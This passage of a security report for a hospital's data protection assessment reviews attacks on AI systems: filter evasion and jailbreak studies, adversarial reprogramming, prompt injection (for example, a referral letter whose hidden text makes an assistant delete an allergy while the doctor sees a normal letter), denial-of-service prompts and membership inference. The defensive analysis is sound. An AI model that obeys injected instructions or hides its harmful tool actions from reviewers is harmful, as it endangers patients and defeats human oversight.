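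Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. They could not show that any two safeguards failed on meaningfully different requests. A guard model, a separate language model that checks prompts and answers, provided most of the protection and cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. However, a second type of attack succeeded 19% of the time with one thirtieth of the budget. Another safeguard distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well under normal conditions but blocked none of the prompts the researchers had optimised against it.

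The full stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% expected from measuring each safeguard separately. Anyone who buys several filters should therefore test them together.

Cunningham and colleagues got better results by combining their two classifiers, whose errors overlapped less than those of two similar classifiers. This fits the formula, under which a second filter helps most when it works differently from the first.

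### Attackers who adapt

Most published attack success rates come from static tests, in which researchers run a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker who meets a filter looks for a way around it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences using attacks that adapted to them. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

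The four filters in the study did no better. Three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who collectively beat every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, the search software succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power and let the search software see each filter's confidence score, advantages that a hospital patient would lack. The results show that the defences can fail against a determined expert, but they don't measure how often the defences will fail against a hospital's ordinary users. The team still considers filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

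Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, gave the attacker much less information. Their automated attack, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, relied only on whether the system blocked each attempt. It took 660,000 queries and $330 to get past the Anthropic filters in service in November 2025, and 800,000 queries and $210 to get past OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. Anthropic began the trial of its newer system in December, so the result doesn't show how well that system would have resisted the attack.

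The price is misleadingly low because the method took months to develop and the researchers used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been blocked long before the attack was finished. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend looking for patterns across many requests as well as judging each one separately. If the hospital counts the questions from each login, it should easily notice 660,000 from one patient.

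Static tests are still useful because a system that fails them will also fail against a skilled attacker. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,500 fixed combinations of mostly published techniques against leading models in June and July 2026, using requests about weapons and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject area. Finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

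Even that zero should be treated with some caution because the team left out all adaptive attacks, and its automatic grader missed 23.6% of the real successes in a check against human judgement.

Results also go out of date quickly, because an update from the supplier can make a system harder or easier to fool. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), an attack succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but was much weaker on the later GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the researchers had reported the problem. In *PHANTOM* (2026), by contrast, a fixed set of attacks that combined images and text succeeded about 8% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on its successor, Opus 4.7.

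### What evasion means for the hospital's DPIA

Evasion can harm people by causing wrong decisions about them. If the hospital let the assistant sort patients' messages by urgency, a patient could word a minor complaint to move it to the front of the queue, and someone with a more serious problem would wait longer. An altered image in a patient's file could cause the assistant to write a false description in a letter. Once the false description is in the record, the feared event is unwanted modification.

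The other harm is disclosure. Suppose an output filter is meant to stop letters that mention another patient, but someone gets the model to phrase its answer so that the filter misses the reference. The feared event is then illegitimate access, and its severity depends on what data was behind the filter. In the patient version, which searches only the logged-in patient's file, a failed filter could expose little beyond memorised parts of the discharge letters. The search restriction holds however someone words a question, because ordinary software enforces it rather than the model. OWASP's advice to minimise data and privileges is more dependable here than any filter, and the CNIL's laboratory warned in 2022 that no defence guaranteed robustness in every case.

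A supplier's statement that its product "blocks 99% of attacks" is of little use for estimating likelihood. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. The hospital should ask the supplier for:

- the success rate of adaptive attacks, by people as well as software, from testers who knew which defences were in place;
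- the attackers' budget in queries, hours and money, and whether the usual rate limits and account bans applied;
- the exact definition of success, with the error rate of any automatic grader;
- the share of legitimate requests that the complete system refuses, measured on hospital letters and patients' questions;
- the version of the model and filters in each test, and a promise to repeat the tests after every update.

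Even a supplier with good answers to all these questions may have tested only for dangerous knowledge, as Cunningham, Timm and their colleagues did. A filter that detects instructions for making a weapon may miss a letter that leaves out the patient's name but gives a rare diagnosis and a small village. The hospital will probably have to arrange a test for such letters itself, and it should use invented patients.

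## Reprogramming: making the system carry out the attacker's task

Reprogramming makes a system do a different job, chosen by the attacker, whereas an evasion attack makes it get its usual job wrong. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) introduced the attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. By changing only the input images, they made networks that recognise objects in photos count squares instead.

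### Counting squares with a photo classifier

The networks sorted photos into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. The researchers drew pictures 36 pixels wide, each with one to ten white squares. They placed each picture in the centre of an image 299 pixels wide and filled the frame around it with the same coloured pattern, which they call an adversarial program. They also assigned an ImageNet category to each possible number of squares, so that "tench" (a fish) meant one square, "goldfish" two, "white shark" three, and so on to "ostrich" for ten.

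The categories have nothing to do with squares, so everything depends on the pattern. The attacker looks for the pattern P that makes this quantity as small as possible over many practice pictures:

−log p(h(y) | x + P) + λ‖W‖², with P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

x is the small picture in its place on the large image, y is the correct number of squares, and h(y) is the category that stands for that number. p is the probability that the network gives to that category. W contains the numbers behind the pattern, three for each pixel, and these are the only numbers the attacker adjusts. M is 0 in the centre and 1 in the frame, which keeps the pattern off the squares. The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, the range the networks expect. The last term discourages large values in W, so that the pattern also works on new pictures, and λ sets how strongly.

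Suppose a picture has three squares. If the network gives "white shark" a probability of 0.1, the first term is about 2.3. If a better pattern raises the probability to 0.9, the term falls to about 0.1. The researchers adjusted the counting pattern this way 100,000 times. After that, an attacker only has to put each new picture in the frame and translate the answer, while the target network does nearly all the computing.

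Elsayed and colleagues tried three new tasks on six networks:

| New task | Accuracy, worst to best network | Accuracy of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6% to 99.99% | about 10% |
| Reading handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.0% to 97.5% | about 10% |
| Sorting small photos into ten categories (CIFAR-10) | 58.6% to 69.1% | about 10% |

The first two results are good enough to use. The third is mediocre, which suggests that a frame of pixels can't make a network perform every task.

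Adversarial training hardly helped, as a network trained this way still read 97.5% of the digits correctly. The simple addition that explains evasion in a linear model doesn't explain reprogramming. In the hospital's linear filter for outgoing scans, a fixed frame would add the same amount to every scan's total. It could make the filter block more or fewer scans, but it couldn't change how the filter processes the picture in the middle. Elsayed and colleagues therefore conclude that reprogramming relies on the nonlinear behaviour of deep networks.

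It is less clear which networks are vulnerable. Most of the untrained networks in the 2018 experiments performed badly, so the researchers concluded that the original training matters. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) got much better results from untrained networks by suitably setting up certain internal layers. They also proved that some kinds of training can make the attack fail on small networks.

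Elsayed and colleagues used the target's weights to find the pattern. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) added a black-box version for text, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) reports that the attack also works when the attacker can only send queries. Someone could in principle make the hospital's filters read digits, but they would gain little because free software does the same job.

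### Whether the attacker retrains the target

The CNIL dossier describes the 2018 attack differently. It says the last step is to retrain the AI system on the altered images, and concludes that reprogramming takes place in both the training and production phases. However, its table lists the attack only under production.

The table, not the description, is correct. Elsayed and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the network's weights but can't change them, and their formula adjusts only the pattern. Englert and Lazić also define the attack as leaving the weights unchanged. The misunderstanding probably arose because the attack does involve training, but the attacker trains the pattern, and can do so on their own computer with a copy of the network.

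A ban on retraining in production doesn't stop reprogramming, and comparing the weights with a trusted copy won't detect it. Retraining the hospital's model to perform a hidden second task would create a backdoor, which belongs under infection.

### When the model takes its task from the prompt

A photo classifier is built for one task, so using it for another is obviously misuse, but a language model gets its task from the prompt. In *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025) treat the 2018 attack and ordinary prompting as versions of the same technique, because both redirect a model through its inputs without changing its weights. By that standard, the hospital reprograms its general-purpose model whenever the software adds the system prompt.

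For such a model, the table entry has to define the attack as setting a task without the authority to do so. This can happen in three main ways.

In direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that the model follows instead of the operator's. For instance, a patient might get the assistant to drop its rule against giving dosage advice. Direct prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, which the report places under evasion.

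In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a document, web page or message that the model processes for somebody else, and needs no login. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. In the hospital, the hidden text could be in a referral letter, and a doctor would set off the attack without knowing the text was there.

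The third way is to use someone else's paid model for unrelated work, which is closest to the attack Elsayed and colleagues described. They suggested that an attacker could make a photo service's classifier solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated accounts, and then create spam accounts. An attacker can give a language model unrelated work just by asking. If a patient has the hospital's assistant write school essays, the hospital pays for the computing. If someone does this with a stolen password, the attack begins with spoofing, and the hospital needs better login security as well as an assistant limited to fewer tasks.

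### Why the model can't reliably separate instructions from data

The hospital's rules and the patient's file reach the model in a single stream of text. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model only predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Nothing in that process marks which parts of the text are commands and which are material to work on.

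Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and the database carries it out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. *StruQ* (2024) proposed the same remedy for language models, which is to send instructions and data as separate inputs and train the model to ignore any instructions in the data.

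David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection because the comparison suggests that a complete fix exists. Training a model to favour some parts of the text, or marking the data with special symbols, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. Prompt injection may therefore never go away the way SQL injection largely has.

Medical text shows how hard the distinction is. A referral letter may say "stop the blood thinner five days before surgery" or "send a copy to the physiotherapist". The assistant should pass on the first instruction to the patient without acting on it, and it may need to mention the second to the doctor. A filter that removed every instruction from the file would also remove much of its medical content. The model therefore has to work out from context who is asking whom to do what, and an attacker can exploit this by writing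 misleading context.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own. Developers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but a language model remains easy to confuse, so the damage is limited only by what its tools can do.

### How often injection works

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) held a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attempt usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and give a final answer that hid it. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and text in a marketing message makes the agent mark an email about a critical deadline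 as read and leave it off the list.

The attacks succeeded against all 13 models, which date from 2025, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools, as the hospital assistant does, were more vulnerable on average (4.8%) than agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

These rates could overstate or understate the risk to a hospital. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. But the rates also include every failed draft, which may make them too low. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 44 attacks from the collection that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. An attacker can therefore refine an attack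 on another system and send the hospital only the finished version.

Other tests have produced much higher rates. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks with success rates above 60%, and 50% to 80% for coding agents. In one set of tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), the rate was 9.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 66.2% for GPT-5.2, each running in its developer's own agent software. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model, and 15.4% as measured by fixed checks.

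The tests use different attacks, tasks and definitions of success, so averaging their results would mean little. A low attack success rate doesn't always indicate good security either. One open model in the DTap tests did better than the GPT models partly because it could handle less text and missed some of the hidden instructions.

### Training a model to resist

Developers can train models to give instructions from the operator and user priority over anything in a document. Newer models seem to be better at this. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But the collection included attacks developed on the older model and none developed on the newer one, so the comparison favours the newer one.

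More training examples don't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. A supplier that advertises a million training attacks should be able to explain how many are distinct.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the model itself. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In a standard model, the word "delete" has the same embedding whether a doctor typed it or it came from a referral letter. ASIDE splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). A word in a document then has a different embedding from the same word in an instruction.

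The researchers fine-tuned several small models with this change, using ordinary examples and no attacks. The average success rate of attacks fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on a test with instructions hidden in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder test. The models remained about as useful as before.

The improvement is real but leaves a large gap, and the tests used fixed attacks, not ones designed to beat ASIDE. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so the hospital couldn't apply it to a model it can reach only through a supplier's interface. The hospital does meet the method's other main requirement, because its software can always identify which text came from a patient's file.

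### Limiting what an injection can do

Another approach accepts that a model may follow a hidden instruction and tries to limit the harm. CaMeL, a design from 2025, divides the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and tests it on systems with several agents.

Suppose a doctor asks the assistant to write to a patient about the latest blood test. The planning model sees the doctor's request but not the patient's file. It writes a short program that finds the latest result, extracts the values, puts them in a letter and saves the draft. A second model reads the file and extracts the values, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from. If the laboratory report contains a hidden instruction to change the patient's address, only the second model reads it,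 and that model can't add a step to the program.

The hidden text can still corrupt the values that go into the letter. CaMeL protects the sequence of actions but doesn't check whether the data is true, so it wouldn't stop the forged referral letter that falsely says a patient tolerates penicillin. The operator can add rules about which data may go to which tool, but the tests of the design didn't include such rules.

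Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a weakness, which they call boundary laundering, in systems where several agents work together. For example, one agent might summarise the patient's file and another might send letters. If the first agent's summary becomes part of the second agent's instructions, hidden text from the file reaches the second agent's planning model as though the doctor had written it. The team's improved version, multi-CaMeL, passes such text through a separate channel that the second planning model can't access.

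Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across five models. With CaMeL on each agent separately, the rate was 0.2%, and with multi-CaMeL it was zero. The unprotected rate varied widely between models, from 36.1% on GPT-4.1 to 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and zero on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result does not prove general resistance, since stronger attacks that adapt to the model might work.

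On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, however, putting CaMeL on each agent cut the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. One reason is that the planning model must decide on all the steps before any of the data has been read.

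If the hospital lost as much as the strongest models did, staff would have to write about 14 more letters in every hundred themselves. That may be acceptable for a system that can change medical records, but the hospital might reasonably choose lighter protection for one that only produces drafts for a doctor to check.

### Unauthorised purposes and altered records in the DPIA

Suppose a doctor adds a manufacturer's brochure about hip implants to the retrieval store. The brochure contains a hidden instruction to recommend the manufacturer's supplements to patients who have had a hip operation. The assistant now uses health data to target advertising, a purpose that neither the hospital nor the patients agreed to.

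This attack is hard to fit into the CNIL's three feared events. The manufacturer hasn't seen any patient's file, and nothing in the files has changed or disappeared. The hospital could stretch "illegitimate access" to cover it, but a separate entry for "use of data for an unauthorised purpose" would be clearer. The entry should also cover hijacked computing. If someone with a login pastes in a list of neighbours and asks the assistant to profile them, the hospital's system processes data about people who may never have been its patients, and the logs keep a copy.

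Altered records are potentially more dangerous. The assistant's tools can save a draft to the patient's record before anyone approves it for sending. An instruction in a referral letter could make the assistant save a version without the patient's penicillin allergy while showing the doctor a normal letter. The competition's requirement that attackers hide the harmful action is relevant here because a doctor who checks the letter hasn't checked what the tools did. In DTap's legal tasks, attackers got GPT-5.4 to insert damaging admissions into court documents in up to 88.2% of cases. The feared event is unwanted modification or disappearance, depending on what happens to the record. Injection can also carry data out of the system, which a later section covers.

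The severity depends mainly on the tools the system can use, and the likelihood depends on who can get text into a file. For the hospital, that includes every clinic that sends referrals and every patient who sends in a document. Attackers' interest is also growing. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. A benchmark's attack success rate can help the hospital compare models, but it doesn't measure how likely someone is to attack the hospital.

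David C recommends a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An outside clinic can't edit the hospital's records, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either once it has read the clinic's letter. It could still propose a change, but a member of staff would have to approve both the letter and the exact change. Ordinary software can enforce this whatever the letter contains. The hospital should also keep earlier versions of each record. It should log failed tool calls too, because an attacker may need several tries.

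Some risk will remain. If the hospital can't tolerate it, David C advises that the task may not be suitable for a language model. For example, the assistant could continue to draft letters while only staff maintain the allergy list.

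## Denial of service: requests that exhaust the system

Denial of service is the manipulation attack that targets availability. CNIL's entry for it covers two rather different kinds of input: images rotated, shifted or overlaid with noise to make them hard to classify, and queries that consume unusually large amounts of electricity.

Only the queries that require heavy computation are clearly denial of service. A noisy image causes a wrong answer rather than a delay, which is the problem described under evasion. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020), which CNIL cites for the heavy queries, tested ordinary evasion attacks on image classifiers that stop computing once their confidence is high enough. One attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 87% to 1% but made it finish sooner, because it quickly reached high confidence in wrong answers. Random noise barely affected the computing time.

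CNIL's choice is defensible if the errors become so frequent that staff stop using the system. But a DPIA should still list wrong answers under "evasion", because limits on computing time, which help against denial of service, don't prevent misread scans.

### From image classifiers to language models

Hong and colleagues attacked multi-exit networks, which have extra classifiers, called exits, at their intermediate layers. The network stops processing a picture at the first exit whose prediction is confident enough, so only hard pictures pass through every layer. They computed tiny pixel changes that pushed every exit towards giving all categories the same probability. With ten categories, each gets about 10%, so no prediction is confident enough and the picture goes through the whole network.

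The researchers scored how much each network used its early exits, from 0 (no early exits) to nearly 1 (most pictures leave very early). On one network, the attack lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.01. They also modelled a small device that handles easy pictures itself and sends the rest to a cloud server. On one test set, the share of pictures sent to the cloud rose from 5% to 96%, and the average delay rose from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. For each millisecond the attacker spent computing, the victim lost about five milliseconds, or about 1.5 on a harder test set.

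This attack stops the network from saving computation but can't make it do more than one full pass, so an operator with enough hardware for full passes would hardly notice it.

An attacker can increase a language model's time or energy use much further. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) searches for inputs that use a lot of time or energy, with a genetic algorithm that needs only black-box access to the model. The algorithm starts with a pool of random inputs, measures how much time or energy each one uses, recombines and alters the top tenth, and repeats.

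The attacks multiplied delay and energy use by up to about 30 on language models, but raised energy use by only 1% to 3% on image models, which do nearly the same work for every picture. Inputs of 50 characters raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. The most demanding texts split into many tokens and produced very long outputs. These results are now mainly of historical interest, partly because the attacks assumed a system that handles one request at a time.

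### Why one request can cost a hundred times as much as another

A language model generates one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the model. To avoid repeating earlier work, the software stores intermediate results for every token in the prompt and the answer so far. It has to read this store, called the key-value cache, for each new token. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, give its size in bytes:

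2 × L × n × h × d × b

L is the number of tokens so far, n is the number of layers, h is the number of attention heads that store results in each layer, d is the length of each stored list of numbers, and b is the number of bytes per number. The factor of 2 counts the two lists each head stores per token, a key and a value.

A small model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, keys and values of 128 numbers each, and 2 bytes per number needs about 147 kilobytes of cache per token. A letter of 300 tokens adds 44 megabytes to the cache, while an answer of 30,000 tokens adds 4.4 gigabytes.

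The long answer also takes at least 100 times as long to generate. At 35 milliseconds per token, about the speed that Wang and colleagues measured on a small model without an attack, the letter takes 10.5 seconds and the long answer takes at least 17.5 minutes. If the hospital's server can handle 20 requests at once, 20 requests for long answers fill it for at least 17.5 minutes.

Reasoning models make it harder to predict how much computation a request will need. They generate intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before the answer, and the number of steps varies with the question. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) found that three reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on sudoku puzzles but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper suggests that tasks with many small, checkable steps lead models to check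 and backtrack repeatedly. How hard a question looks to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much computation it will need.

### Free slots and full memory

The 20-slot example assumes the attacker gets every slot. Modern server software makes this difficult through continuous batching, which admits a waiting request as soon as any running one finishes. Short letters can therefore keep passing through any slots the attacker doesn't hold. In one test by Wang and colleagues, 50% to 75% of requests were hostile and drew very long answers, yet other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token.

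Memory is the weaker point. In the example above, a graphics card with 27 gigabytes free for the cache is nearly full after six answers of 30,000 tokens, even though 14 slots are empty. New requests then have to wait, and the software may interrupt running ones and redo part of their work later. Wang and colleagues designed an attack to keep a server in this state, estimating how full its memory was from its response speed. They compared it with ExtendAttack, an earlier method that prolongs reasoning. The table shows the average wait for a first token, in seconds:

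| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack | New attack, plain-text version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

Wang and colleagues' own figures for Gemma and DeepSeek don't support their claim that earlier attacks are largely ineffective. Once long answers fill the memory, they can delay other users considerably.

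The server in these tests used default settings, with no limit on how much memory each customer could use. Spreading the model over eight graphics cards defeated the attack. A hospital that runs its own model on a single card is therefore more exposed than one that uses a large supplier's service.

### Long reasoning and agents in loops

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes overthinking from unbounded drift. A model that overthinks stays on the task and eventually stops, but generates far more than the task needs. In unbounded drift, the output no longer moves reliably towards an end, for example because the model repeats the same passage until something cuts it off.

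The prompts in *ReasoningBomb* (2026) make models overthink. The most effective version produced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,222 and 4,276 for two sets of ordinary questions. The effect depends heavily on the setting. When Kumar and colleagues tried the method on OpenAI's o1 in their own test, reasoning grew by a factor of only 1.12.

The OverThink attack uses indirect prompt injection to plant a laborious but harmless-looking puzzle in a document. The model works on the puzzle and still answers the user's question correctly. The attack increased reasoning tokens by factors of 13, 46 and 12 on three sets of questions. *CODE* (2026) applies the same idea to poisoned documents in a retrieval store.

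The hospital could receive such a puzzle in a referral letter. The doctor would still get a correct draft, but later than usual. A puzzle in a shared treatment guideline could delay many more drafts.

Some requests slow the system by accident. According to *Inducing Overthink* (2026), Fan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models tend to repeat their reasoning when a question lacks essential information, instead of declining to answer. A doctor who asks for a letter about a blood test that isn't in the file could trigger this.

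Agents can waste resources through repeated actions as well as long answers. *Clawdrain* (2026) summarises several such attacks, including one in which hostile input makes an agent repeat irrelevant actions. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious tool returns messages that keep the agent calling it. The final answer is still correct, so checking it does not reveal the waste. Zhang and colleagues describe CORBA, an attack in which a prompt copies itself from agent to agent and keeps them all busy. *Clawdrain* also notes that there is little evidence from real deployments about attacks through third-party instructions that stay installed in an agent.

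### Running up the bill

Some attacks exhaust the budget while the server keeps running normally. Security researchers call this denial of wallet, a term they had already used for cloud services that charge by use. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) examines these attacks on agents that call tools.

The financial damage depends on the model's price. Kumar and colleagues list GPT-5.5 Pro at $270 per million output tokens. At that price, a 30,000-token answer costs $8.10, and a thousand of them cost $8,100. At $1.50 per million, the price Wang and colleagues assume in their cost model, the same thousand answers cost $45. Suppliers generally charge for reasoning tokens as output, even when the customer can't see them.

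Attackers who pay for their own tokens have a financial reason to stop, but the hospital pays when the attacker is a patient with a free login or someone who plants a puzzle in a document. A monthly spending limit protects the hospital's money, but if the service stops at the limit, an attacker can make it unavailable by using up the budget. Setting an early alarm and reserving part of the budget for urgent work is safer.

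### What limits cost legitimate users

An output cap stops an answer after a set number of tokens. Shumailov and colleagues recommend basing the cap on measurements of normal requests taken before launch. Wang and colleagues note that a strict cap also keeps long answers from filling the memory. But the cap may cut off a long letter, such as one about a patient who spent two months in intensive care. If reasoning counts towards the cap, the model can use all its tokens before it starts the letter, and the hospital still pays for them.

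Capping the length of each answer doesn't stop an agent from making 200 short calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore want limits to cover the whole process, including reasoning and tool calls. They also warn that most existing methods for shortening reasoning are designed to save money in normal use and may not withstand an attacker.

Per-user quotas work better if they count tokens instead of requests, because one request can use as much compute as a hundred. A limit of 20,000 generated tokens per user per hour allows about 66 letters of 300 tokens and stops a single answer of 30,000. However, a secretary working through a backlog may run out of quota. If a poisoned referral letter triggers the excess output, the tokens count against the doctor who opened the file, so the quota can lock out the victim. An attacker with several accounts can also spread requests across them, though this is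 harder where each login belongs to a known patient.

Server software can also share capacity more evenly, or let small requests overtake a large one that is waiting for memory. Wang and colleagues warn that doing this too aggressively may mean legitimate users with long texts are never served. In a hospital, this could block requests about the sickest patients, whose files are often the longest.

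A timeout ends any request that takes too long and frees its memory. During an attack, ordinary requests also slow down, so a strict timeout cancels them too, and automatic retries add to the load. The hospital needs a fallback, such as a smaller model without reasoning, a standard letter template or staff who write the letter themselves. Each option takes longer or produces a worse letter, and staff who haven't written a discharge letter for a year may need practice.

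Filters that look for strange text can catch the odd strings that some attacks rely on, but they are less useful against the plain-text prompts in the study by Wang and colleagues, which read like normal requests. An alarm that triggers when a letter uses many times the usual number of tokens would also catch puzzles hidden in documents.

### Availability in the hospital's DPIA

Article 32 GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk. The measures it names include the ability to ensure the ongoing availability, resilience, confidentiality and integrity of processing systems, and to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident. In CNIL's method, the closest feared event to denial of service is the disappearance of data, although here the data still exists and is only temporarily unusable through the system.

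The severity of an outage depends on what people rely on the assistant for. If it only drafts letters and fails for three hours, staff can open the patient files in the ordinary records system and write the urgent letters themselves. Most patients would just get their letters later. The exception is a letter with a deadline, such as one telling a patient to stop taking a blood thinner before an operation.

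If the hospital also used the assistant to sort patients' messages by urgency, a message about chest pain could go unread during the same three hours. The attack and its likelihood would be the same, but the severity would be far higher. The fallback would also have to start automatically, because a patient at home can't tell that the sorting has stopped. Any message the assistant hasn't sorted within a few minutes should go straight to a nurse, even if it exceeds the length limit.

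A large bill doesn't in itself harm patients, so it belongs in the hospital's financial risk assessment. It belongs in the DPIA only if it could lead the hospital or the supplier to switch off a service that patients depend on.

Likelihood is harder to rate because, as with prompt injection, test results don't show how often anyone will attack. Overload can also happen without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues cite the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which was disrupted by heavy traffic and an underestimate of the computation that reasoning requires. The hospital should therefore rate the likelihood of an outage from any cause, after testing the assistant with the longest files at the busiest hour.

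## Membership inference: finding out whose data was used in training

In membership inference, the attacker already has all or much of a record and infers only whether it was in the training data.

Finding out that someone's data was used in training can itself harm that person. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model that works out medicine doses for people with a particular disease. If its developers trained it only on patients with that disease, anyone who finds out that a man's clinical record was in the training data learns that he probably has the disease.

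The hospital's 40,000 discharge letters come from every ward, so membership in the training data shows only that someone stayed there, which anyone with a copy of the letter already knows. The risk grows if the hospital selects letters by a fact the letters don't mention. Suppose it fine-tuned a second model only on letters to patients who also attend its addiction clinic. Confirming that a letter about a broken wrist was in that model's training data would then reveal the patient's addiction.

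Shokri and colleagues distinguish membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. If a model has learned that a certain symptom often goes with a certain disease, anyone can apply that knowledge to any person with the symptom, even a patient whose letter was left out of the training data. Membership inference concerns the extra risk that people run because their own data was used in training.

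### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues attacked classifiers that return a probability for each category. Such a model is often more confident about its training records than about new ones, but an outsider doesn't know what the difference looks like. Their solution was to build shadow models, imitations of the target with training data that the attacker chooses. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target's training data. These can be similar real records, records generated from population statistics, or random ones adjusted until the target classifies them with high confidence.
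2. The attacker trains several shadow models on different parts of this collection, if possible with the same commercial service that produced the target.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of new ones, and labels the answers "in" and "out".
4. With these labelled answers, the attacker trains a further classifier, the attack model, to tell "in" from "out".
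5. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and passes the answer to the attack model.

In one test, researchers used Google's prediction service to train a model on 10,000 discharge records from Texas hospitals. The model predicted which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone, and the researchers attacked it with ten shadow models. For half of the procedures, more than 70% of the records that the attack labelled as members were members. For over 20 procedures, the figure was above 85%. Guessing would have given 50%, because half of the test records were members. The attack was easier because the model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned its training records too closely. It predicted the correct procedure for about 66% of its training records but only 51% of new ones.

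### The likelihood-ratio test

High confidence is weak evidence of membership if the record is easy to predict. Any competent model will do well on a routine letter about a cataract operation, whether or not the letter was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the target model's confidence with the confidence expected for that particular record. This approach, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), largely replaced the older method.

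The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record and half without. For each, the attacker takes the probability p that the model gives to the correct answer and converts it to a score:

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

This conversion spreads out probabilities close to 0 and 1, so that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The models trained with the record give one curve, with mean μ_in and variance σ²_in, and the others give a second, with μ_out and σ²_out. The attacker then computes the target's own score, φ_obs, and divides the heights of the two curves at that point:

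Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out)

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

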